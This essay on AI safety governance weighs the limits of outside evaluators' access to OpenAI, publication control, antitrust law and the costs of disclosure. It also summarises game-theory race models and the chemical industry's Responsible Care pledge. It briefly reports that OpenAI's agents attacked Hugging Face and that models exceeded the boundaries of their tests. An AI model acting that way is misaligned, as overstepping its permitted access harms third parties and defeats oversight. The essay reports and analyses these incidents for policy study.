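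Critics said this fell well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore could not report a broken promise through Apollo without OpenAI knowing.

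OpenAI can also approve members of the research teams in many cases, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had proposed in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

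OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as useful work with credible partners but thought they did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

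Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which may be a sign of independence, but its role still resembles a contractor's more than an auditor's.

OpenAI had also recently fired three safety employees who had worked closely with outside investigators. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were the first two names on the 2025 paper on readable reasoning. Korbak had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason involved inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was justified, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell evaluators. All three fired employees said they saw the November terms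 as a retreat from Altman's promise.

### Who controls publication

The arrangements differ most in what happens when an evaluator wants to publish something that the company would rather keep private.

| Arrangement | Who decides what the public sees |
|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | The investigators wrote the report, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
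| Anthropic and evaluators it has worked with before | The evaluators, according to Anthropic |
| Anthropic and new evaluators | Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Apollo, but OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| OpenAI and METR, November 2026 | METR, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Transluce, after redactions, but it cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
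| OpenAI and Goodfire | Goodfire, after redactions, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's staff |

Apollo's terms contain the most detailed protection. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if it establishes the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers would not learn what the information was.

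Transluce's restriction is serious because it could keep the public from hearing about weaknesses Transluce finds in how OpenAI tests unreleased models. Companies use their newest models internally before the public can, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran mostly on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

All of these arrangements also let the company choose its evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed a legal requirement that large developers hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, with a rating and assignment system to stop them from shopping for a lenient one. Companies could still limit access, but they would have less power to replace an evaluator who criticized them.

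### Public release and private exchange

Developers can also share safety information with each other but not with the public. The members of the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Felstead found very few public details about how it works, so it is hard to know whether it has prevented any harm.

Private exchange is faster than publication and can include details that would help attackers if made public. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI began a security investigation after its agents caused an outage. It restarted the experiments two days later, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. A careful public report could hardly have appeared before the attack, since the later outside investigation took four weeks from agreement to publication. But OpenAI could have privately warned other developers within hours, and they could have checked their own systems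 for similar behaviour.

However, a warning shared only within the Forum might not have helped Hugging Face, which was not a member. Public release reaches potential victims as well as developers, including companies outside the Forum. xAI was not on the membership list that Felstead gave in 2025, so it might never have used Petri to audit Grok if Anthropic had shared Petri only through the Forum.

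Developers could warn each other privately first and publish later, as security researchers do. They would need to agree on a deadline, though, or a company could keep postponing publication.

### Antitrust law

Competition law treats public release and private exchange differently. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A developer that independently decides to publish a test has made no agreement, so it faces little risk under Section 1. If competitors exchange unreleased models or confidential research plans, a court could ask whether they also weakened competition between themselves.

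Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Joint safety testing would probably fall under the rule of reason. A joint promise to pause development is legally riskier because it can look like a cartel's agreement to restrict output. Yet Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available.

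Even if a court would eventually approve a collaboration, companies may avoid it because they don't know this in advance. In December 2024, the US Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described arrangements that were unlikely to cause trouble. Felstead suggests several ways to reduce the uncertainty:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already guarantees joint research ventures the rule of reason and limits damages. The law excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead would add a narrow exception for temporary pauses tied to specific dangers.
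- Congress could copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts the exchange of information about cyber threats from antitrust law.
- The two agencies could issue new guidelines that cover AI safety research.
- Companies could ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan before they carry it out.

A narrow bill by senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would exempt the sharing of data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Supporters had reportedly got it into a defence bill by September 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

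Antitrust law may be less of an obstacle to cooperation on safety than companies have suggested. In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that US antitrust regulators were also signalling scepticism about an exemption. The law might still limit how closely companies cooperate. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models when they evaluated each other's systems in 2025, though both already had reason to keep unreleased models from a competitor.

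An exemption would protect private exchange but do little for publication, so it could encourage companies to share findings only with each other. Congress could counter this by requiring companies that use the exemption to publish whatever they can safely release.

### Whether disclosure costs more than silence

Companies may hesitate to admit failures if those that stay silent fare better. OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives them some reason to hesitate. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outsiders investigate and published its own account. On 4 August it disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models exceeded the boundaries of their tests (OpenAI, 2026). California sued OpenAI on the day the company announced its embedded assessors, and used the company's publications as evidence.

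But OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret, because Hugging Face had discovered it first. The suit also concerns the attack itself, so California might have sued even if OpenAI had published nothing.

The revelations about OpenAI's agents prompted a wave of similar admissions from other developers, ITPro reported. A company risks less embarrassment when its competitors are admitting failures too. Companies can also admit problems more easily once they have fixed them. OpenAI, for example, presented the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent as evidence that outside testing works.

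Openness can also improve a company's reputation among specialists. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic earned the highest overall grade, partly for its relatively strong transparency. OpenAI led in risk assessment, partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. However, the index is designed to reward transparency, and a good grade is unlikely to offset the harm from a major lawsuit.

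The evidence from 2026 cannot settle the question because nobody can count the failures that companies hid. A fair comparison would need companies with similarly serious failures, some of which disclosed them while others did not. Companies that stayed silent appear in the record only if their failures were exposed, and then as scandals.

A simple calculation shows what matters to a company that considers only its own costs. Let *D* be the cost of disclosing a failure, *H* the cost if others expose it after the company has hidden it, and *q* the chance of such exposure. The company does better by disclosing if

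*D* < *q* × *H*.

Suppose disclosure would cost a company $100 million and exposure after a cover-up would cost it $400 million. The company should disclose if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 25%. Published tests raise this chance, as do evaluators who can speak freely. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish may hardly raise it.

Laws can change the other two quantities. Anthropic has proposed rules that would require large developers to report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months. Hiding an incident would then be an offence in itself, which would raise *H*. Disclosure would also single out a company less, because its largest competitors would have to report too.

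## What economic models predict when developers race

How much caution serves a company's own interests may depend on what its rivals do. Economists analyse this with game theory. They specify what each company wants and can do, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company would gain by changing only its own choice. Economists can use these models to check whether an argument about incentives is logically consistent, but not to forecast how dangerous AI will be, because they have to assume most of the numbers. Some of the models cast doubt on the idea that better safety research always makes a race safer.

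### Risk compensation

The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an interactive tool from the AI governance research centre GovAI, presents a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers discover a cheap way to make AI systems safer and every company learns of it, yet a few years later the systems on the market are as risky as before. One explanation is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety improvement has made risk-taking less dangerous.

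The tool implements a model from a 2022 working paper by Robert Trager and four co-authors. According to Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the tool with Trager, each company chooses how much performance to give up for safety. A company with a higher-performing system earns more, provided there is no disaster.

In a hypothetical example, two companies each sell a system with a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A safety breakthrough cuts this risk to 5% at the same level of performance. One company then builds a stronger system with a risk of 8%, which is still safer than its old one. Its rival responds with an even stronger one, and both companies end up with better products but the original 10% risk.

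Modeling Cooperation notes that risk compensation usually removes only part of the benefit of seatbelts and bicycle helmets. When companies compete, it can remove the whole benefit of a safety improvement. Total risk can also rise above its original level, but the group considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions.

The model has an exception for companies that care little about safety. Such a company may already have pushed performance as far as it practically can. If so, it can't turn a safety improvement into more performance, and the improvement reduces risk. Safety research may therefore do the most good when companies are reckless.

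If a voluntary pledge makes companies somewhat more cautious, they have room to use the next safety improvement to increase performance, and the research does less good than it would have without the pledge. General caution and safety research would then be substitutes. If a pledge limited performance instead, companies that kept it could use a safety improvement only to become safer.

### The prize for arriving first

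*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar race using illustrative inputs. The paper is a single-author preprint by the economist Li Gan, who discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code.

In the main version, three identical labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research always gets 5%. Each lab chooses a constant share *x* for capability research, and customers get the rest. At full speed *x* is 50%, and the labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

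Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. Written with slightly different letters from his, it is

λ = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*G*).

Here *h* is the danger from a system at the current level of capability, *v* is how fast capability grows, and *k* is the danger that each unit of new capability adds. *G* is the lab's stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of danger. A slower lab learns more about safety before it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to the danger at that level.

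The cumulative hazard *H* is the hazard added up over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is *P* = 1 − e^(−*H*). In the baseline, *H* is about 1.39, so *P* is 75%.

In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab has a business worth *B*, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth Π. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the market rewards being first. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

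The remaining symbols are:

- *N*, the number of labs, which is 3;
- *r*, the rate at which a lab discounts future money, which is 0.25% a month;
- π, the prize's share of everything the labs could gain, or Π/(Π + *NB*), which is 0.5;
- *V*, the "value of a month", or how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard.

Gan then works out how long a racing lab is willing to delay. If it arrives a month later, the hazard falls by only *V*/*N*, because the lab causes just one *N*th of the industry's danger. The delay costs it *r*, because it gets its money later, and κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, because it is less likely to win the prize. The lab slows down until the benefit and the cost are equal. Multiplying both by *N* gives the condition for a racing lab:

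*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

A common rule sets one value of *x* for all the labs, chosen to maximise their combined payoff. It takes the whole hazard into account, and the prize drops out because one of the labs will win it at any common speed. The condition is then

*V* = *r*.

With Gan's numbers, the right-hand side is about 8.3% a month for a racing lab (0.75% + 7.5%) and 0.25% under the rule. A racing lab therefore refuses any delay that cuts the cumulative hazard by less than 0.083 a month, while under the rule a cut of 0.0025 a month is enough to justify delay.

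| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

To reach 6%, the labs would have to almost stop capability research for nearly six years. The last row is probably closer to what governments might agree on.

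The racing speed and the 75% are inputs to the model. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. He also tried a probability of 25%, for which the common rule gives 3.8%. With a probability below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed racing speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%, though those estimates, unlike his, do not assume a race at full speed.

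### Better safety research with and without a rule

Gan also varied how much safety knowledge a month of research produces. This is the closest proxy for open safety research, since shared tests and methods should help each lab learn faster. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75.0% to 66.1% in a race and from 5.8% to 4.9% under the common rule.

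Racing labs would have reached 63.0% at their old speed. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, which cancels about a quarter of the improvement. Across the larger improvements that Gan tested, faster racing cancels 26–34% of the safety gain, so risk compensation is substantial but most of the benefit remains.

The rule and the research are complements, by the test set out at the start, if the research prevents more harm with the rule than without it. Whether they meet that test depends on how one measures the harm prevented.

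| Measure | Reduction in a race | Reduction under the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of probability | 8.9 | 0.9 | Substitutes |
| Proportion of the probability | 12% | 16% | Complements |
| Proportion of the cumulative hazard | 22% | 16% | Substitutes |

The last row uses the formula *H* = −ln(1 − *P*). *H* falls from 1.39 to 1.08 in the race and from 0.060 to 0.050 under the rule.

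The two proportional measures disagree because a probability can't exceed 100%. When the hazard is very high, a large cut in it barely changes the probability of catastrophe. Reducing *H* from 5 to 4, for example, cuts the hazard by a fifth but lowers the probability only from 99.3% to 98.2%. Measuring by probability therefore understates how much research achieves in a dangerous race.

The result also depends on the size of the improvement. Doubling the productivity of safety research lowers the probability by about 41% in the race and 40% under the rule, so the one measure that suggested research and the rule were complements no longer does.

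Percentage points are the right measure for minimising expected harm, because each point represents the same expected loss whatever the starting level. On that measure, the rule and the research are substitutes because the rule leaves little risk for research to remove, though risk is still lowest with both.

This test is seriously limited as evidence about voluntary commitments, because Gan's common rule binds every lab. He does not report how better safety research would combine with a pledge that only some labs keep.

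### Pledges to slow down

In Gan's model, if one lab voluntarily cuts its capability research to the 0.06% that the common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that the rule would achieve.

A fall of 18 percentage points is worthwhile, and twice as large as the fall that the 25% improvement in safety research produced in the race. But by Gan's formulas, the lab's chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about 1%. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its pledge to pause.

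A shared pledge wouldn't hold either. If all three labs promised to go at the speed of the common rule, another month of delay would be worth only 0.25%, far less than the 8.3% a racing lab needs before it will wait, so each lab would gain by breaking the promise. By the same formulas, arriving a month earlier would raise a lab's expected payoff by about 2.7%, or $2.7 billion per month for a lab that expected to be worth $100 billion. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation in California's SB 53 would not discourage a lab from breaking the promise.

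Gan concludes that the White House Accord will not slow the race, because it doesn't limit speed. Its audits could still reduce risk by getting labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe in a race would fall to 53.6%, with the labs putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. With the same safety share under a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4.1%. Making the Accord's terms law would not close this gap, since each lab could still choose its own speed.

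Gan's conclusion about speed is convincing, but it covers only part of the Accord's purpose. He acknowledges that he does not model how well monitoring and oversight work. An audit that discovered a lab had lost track of its agents might prevent a disaster without slowing anyone down or changing the safety budget.

### Publishing capabilities

In Gan's model, openness is very beneficial, but only when it is openness about capability findings. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, no lab could get ahead, and the prize would no longer reward speed. Each lab's research would also advance all the others and add to a hazard they share. A lab deciding how much research to do would then take the whole hazard into account, and the condition would be *V* = *r*, the same as under the common rule.

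Gan describes this as an ideal case. A lab that delayed publishing its findings would have a head start until they came out, and one that kept some research private would again have a reason to speed up. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would have access to the published findings too.

The result therefore doesn't support the kind of openness that AI companies mostly practise. Anthropic gave away Petri, its tool for auditing models, but developers keep their training methods secret. In Gan's model, sharing safety tools while hiding capability research would make safety research more productive, but developers would still compete for the prize. Total research transparency, which Cotra discusses, would come much closer to Gan's ideal case.

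A company can also reveal how capable its systems are without revealing how it built them. In a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this can be dangerous because competitors who know each other's positions in the race take fewer safety precautions. In a preliminary 2022 draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager found that this result depends on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning.

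Revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. Competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less, but those who learn that they are nearly level neglect safety to get ahead. The danger from close competition is very strong in the 2016 model because even the slightest lead guarantees victory. Emery and colleagues find that when luck matters more, public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than secrecy.

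Many voluntary commitments require companies to report what their models can do. On this account, such reports are more likely to help if customers can easily switch between several good models, and more likely to do harm if the first company to reach a given capability level keeps most of the market.

Emery and colleagues also consider the possibility that the losing side causes a disaster. The more overall safety depends on the loser, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because competitors who are behind cut more corners. Each side can also free ride on the other's spending on safety.

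### When nobody can see a rival stop

In January 2026, interviewers at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model of why companies may keep racing even when they would all like to stop.

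Two firms develop a technology that becomes more dangerous as it advances. A disaster would end both firms' profits for good. Each firm earns more when its own technology is better and less when its rival's is better. Either can stop developing at any time and keep earning money from what it has built, but it can't start again. The danger ends only when both have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they develop the technology only up to a limit. Beyond a certain level of technology, a firm would rather stop than continue, as long as its rival stops too. It can count on this because the rival will see it stop and will then prefer to stop as well.

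This reasoning is weaker if a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped first loses business and still faces the danger. If the delay is long enough, it can be rational for each firm to continue as long as it expects the other to, and disaster is certain if both do. Outcomes in which both stop are also possible. If the delay is short enough, both firms always stop eventually, and they overshoot the limit by an expected distance that is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

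Fudenberg and Koh also model the case where each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms will very probably not race forever. Faster detection doesn't always help, because each firm then loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in detection can therefore make an early stop impossible, while a larger improvement can make it possible again.

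This helps explain why pledges to slow down fail in Gan's model, where labs choose a speed once and can't respond to what the others do. When labs can respond, a promise to stop if others stop becomes more credible the sooner everyone can check it. Research on how to verify that a competitor has halted a training run would complement such a promise, as would evaluators who can publish quickly. However, real companies can resume development, so a stop is less reassuring than in the model.

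Research that reduces the danger itself has a less welcome effect, because the firms then go further before they stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard starts at λ₀ and grows exponentially at a rate *g* as the technology advances. The firms reach their limit when the hazard rises to a fixed level *b*, which depends on profits. The cumulative hazard up to that point is

*H* = (*b* − λ₀)/*g*.

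With *b* = 0.8, *g* = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2, which are among the values they use for illustration, *H* is 1.5 and the probability of disaster is 78%. A safety breakthrough that halves the hazard at every level of technology reduces λ₀ to 0.1. If both firms still go to their limit, *H* rises to 1.75 and the probability to 83%, because the breakthrough only delays the same rise in hazard and adds a safer stretch before it. Modeling Cooperation considers this outcome possible but unlikely, and the outcome depends on the breakthrough working equally well at every level of technology.

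### Waiting for a test

Companies also race to release products before they have finished testing them. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each release a product immediately or spend one period testing it first. The test never rejects a safe product, but it may miss a flaw in an unsafe one. An unsafe product causes harm *D* to society. The company pays for only part of that harm, then withdraws the product. If only one company releases immediately and its product is safe, it keeps more than half the market when its rival enters.

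Suppose two products are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 55% chance that both are unsafe. A company with no competitor earns 1 per period from a safe product, while an unsafe product costs the company 1 in liability. A company that goes first keeps 80% of the market.

If both companies release at once, each bears half of an expected first-period loss of 0.10 (0.55 − 0.45), or 0.05. If one of them waits instead, its later market share falls from 50% to 20% whenever the products are safe, which costs it 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.135 on average. It therefore prefers to release at once. In this example the same is true if its rival waits, so both products go on sale untested. The expected harm then depends on whether the companies wait and how good their tests are:

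| Expected harm to society | Test catches 50% of flaws | Test catches 95% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies release at once | 0.55*D* | 0.55*D* |
| Both companies wait for the test | 0.41*D* | 0.05*D* |

Better tests prevent no harm if both companies release immediately, because neither uses them. If both wait, better tests prevent a further 0.36*D* of harm. A commitment to wait and research on testing are clear complements here, unlike the common rule and safety research in Gan's model. Many safety frameworks contain a similar commitment to wait.

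The companies would still be tempted to break the promise. With the more accurate test, they would earn more together by waiting, but each would do better by releasing first. An early release might be easier to notice than a secret increase in research, because customers can see it.

Choi and colleagues also find an unusual kind of free riding. When products are similar, one company's release reveals whether the other's is safe. If tests are poor and going first brings little advantage, each company may hold back and let the other take the risk. The two then release less than would maximise their combined profits. The public may not lose from this, because society does best if neither company releases early when the possible harm is very large and both periods matter about equally. The model doesn't cover free riding on published safety research.

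### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half.

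| Points for a player in each round | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the proportion of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

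The researchers registered two main predictions before the experiment. They expected players to make fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected players' general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players copied their rivals. If a player had just played safe and was level in the race, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safe, those further ahead were less likely to turn to unsafe development, but this result only just reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another.

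These findings come from exploratory analysis, which is more likely than a preregistered test to turn up chance patterns. The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices. The risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas a catastrophe would hurt everyone.

If risk compensation holds, people take more risks when risk-taking becomes less dangerous, so players facing a 60% maximum should have made more unsafe choices than those facing 90%. They did not. This is weak evidence against a strong effect, since people playing briefly for small sums may not calculate as carefully as a company with billions at stake. If players do tend to copy each other, a visible commitment by one developer could matter more than Gan's calculation suggests, because the others could copy its safe behavior.

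### What the models leave out

In the models by Gan, by Fudenberg and Koh, and by Choi and colleagues, companies cannot choose how much to spend on safety. Gan fixes this amount because the labs in his model earn nothing from customers during the race. If they could choose, they would move all the computing power that serves customers into safety research, which no real company would do.

This is a large omission, because most voluntary commitments concern safety effort, such as testing, security and monitoring, and few limit speed. Published research could increase that effort by making it cheaper, or reduce it by encouraging free riding. Gan's model leaves out both effects. The model by Trager and his co-authors lets companies choose their level of safety effort, but this also allows competition to wipe out the whole benefit of a breakthrough.

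Customers could weaken the incentive to race by paying for safety that protects them. Choi and colleagues include part of this effect in their model, where an unsafe product earns nothing.

The law could weaken the incentive too. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a company with no competitors releases its product at the right time for society if its liability is

*L* = *D*/(1 + *C*),

where *C* is the benefit to consumers as a multiple of the company's profit. If consumers gain twice as much as the company, it should pay a third of the harm. With two companies, correct liability is not enough, because each still wants to be first. Liability also has a limit that the formula ignores. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit loses force for the largest disasters.

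None of these models includes reputation. In Gan's model, a company that breaks a pledge on speed gains about 2.7% of its expected value for every month it saves, so the pledge would hold only if the damage to the company's reputation outweighed that gain. The size of that damage can't be determined from theory alone.

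## Chemicals and salt: industry pledges measured against public data

Some older industries have records long enough for researchers to compare companies that made a promise with companies that didn't. The American chemical industry is the most useful example. Since 1987, federal law has required its plants to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures. Economists could therefore check whether companies that promised to pollute less had done so, without relying on what those companies chose to disclose.

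### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites industry figures showing that favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so a careful company could suffer for a rival's accident.

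The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Joining the association was voluntary, but members had to adopt the programme. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, workers' safety and emergency planning.

The codes specified procedures and left the results to each company. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. As King and Lenox point out, a company could satisfy it by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that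 persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had their own versions of the programme, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. After the BP oil spill of 2010, a national commission recommended that American oil and gas drillers adopt a similar programme.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress created the public register of emissions, the Toxics Release Inventory, in 1986. A chemical plant must report if it has at least ten full-time employees and makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. Plants estimate their own releases, so the figures contain errors. Plants must report whether or not their owners belong to Responsible Care, so researchers have the same information about members and non-members.

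The raw figures say little about harm, because a pound of one chemical can be thousands of times more dangerous than a pound of another. King and Lenox dealt with this by using another public source, the thresholds above which a company must report an accidental spill. For a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic the threshold is one pound, while for isopropyl alcohol it is 5,000 pounds. They gave each chemical a weight *w* equal to one divided by its threshold. If a plant releases *e*(*c*) pounds of chemical *c*, its toxicity-weighted emissions are

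*E* = *w*(1)·*e*(1) + *w*(2)·*e*(2) + … + *w*(*n*)·*e*(*n*).

A plant that releases 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol scores 10 + 1 = 11. King and Lenox then estimated what a typical plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry would emit that year, and measured how far each plant was above or below this level.

The register discloses companies' conduct, while the toxicity thresholds are closer to open safety research. King and Lenox needed both, along with employee numbers from a business database, to test the pledge. They published their results more than ten years after the programme began. Until then, people could look up individual plants, but nobody had worked out whether members as a group were doing better than other companies.

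### How selection can mislead

Selection effects can make a pledge look more effective than it is if careful companies are the ones that sign, but they can also hide its success. In a hypothetical industry of 100 equal-sized plants, half use an old process and emit 100 tonnes a year each, and half use a newer process and emit 20 tonnes each. A pledge reduces emissions by 10% at every plant that joins. Owners of the older plants worry more about their reputation, so 40 of those plants join, and 10 of the newer ones.

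| Emissions per plant (invented) | Old process | New process | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 90 tonnes (40 plants) | 18 tonnes (10 plants) | 75.6 tonnes |
| Non-members | 100 tonnes (10 plants) | 20 tonnes (40 plants) | 36 tonnes |

The average member pollutes more than twice as much as the average non-member, even though the pledge works at every plant. The same comparison can also make an ineffective pledge look successful. If 40 of the newer plants and 10 of the older ones had joined a pledge that did nothing, members would average 36 tonnes and non-members 84.

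A researcher who knows which process each plant uses can compare plants that use the same one and recover the true 10%. But some differences, such as how much a manager cares about safety, do not appear in any database. Comparing changes over time removes differences that stay constant, but it still fails if the two groups would have changed at different speeds anyway. Dirty plants might improve quickly because they have cheap cuts left to make, or slowly because they depend on old equipment.

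### What happened to pollution

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members tended to be large and well known, and they owned about a third of the plants. Like the members in the invented example, they were also dirtier than companies of similar size in the same branches of the industry.

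After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 a year on a scale where 1 is the typical spread between similar plants. King and Lenox also ran a stricter analysis that compared each company with its own record when it was outside the programme. The gap was not statistically significant in that analysis, which relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They concluded that the programme had not helped, but were cautious about claiming that it had done harm.

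The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period. Non-members accounted for most of the acceleration, with their emissions falling about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, compared with about 2 points for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' and the public's attention to companies outside it. The public first saw the register's figures in 1989, the year the programme began, so the data may also have put pressure on all companies while membership protected some from it. If so, the pledge made the public data less effective. King and Lenox could not test this because the register and the programme began at almost the same time.

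Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger returned to the question in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. To account for selection, they used instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but do not otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study.

The economists illustrate this with Dow Chemical. If local politicians press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs the company less, since it has to make some of the improvements anyway. Dow's plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. By comparing plants whose membership depends on such outside circumstances, researchers can separate the effect of the programme from existing differences between plants whose owners join and plants whose owners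 don't. The method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana, because the pressure in New Jersey then affects pollution in Louisiana other than through membership.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent non-members. Emissions at the average plant were falling by 4% a year, so the increase cancelled out three to four years of reductions. Members may have made less effort because they felt safer from criticism and regulators.

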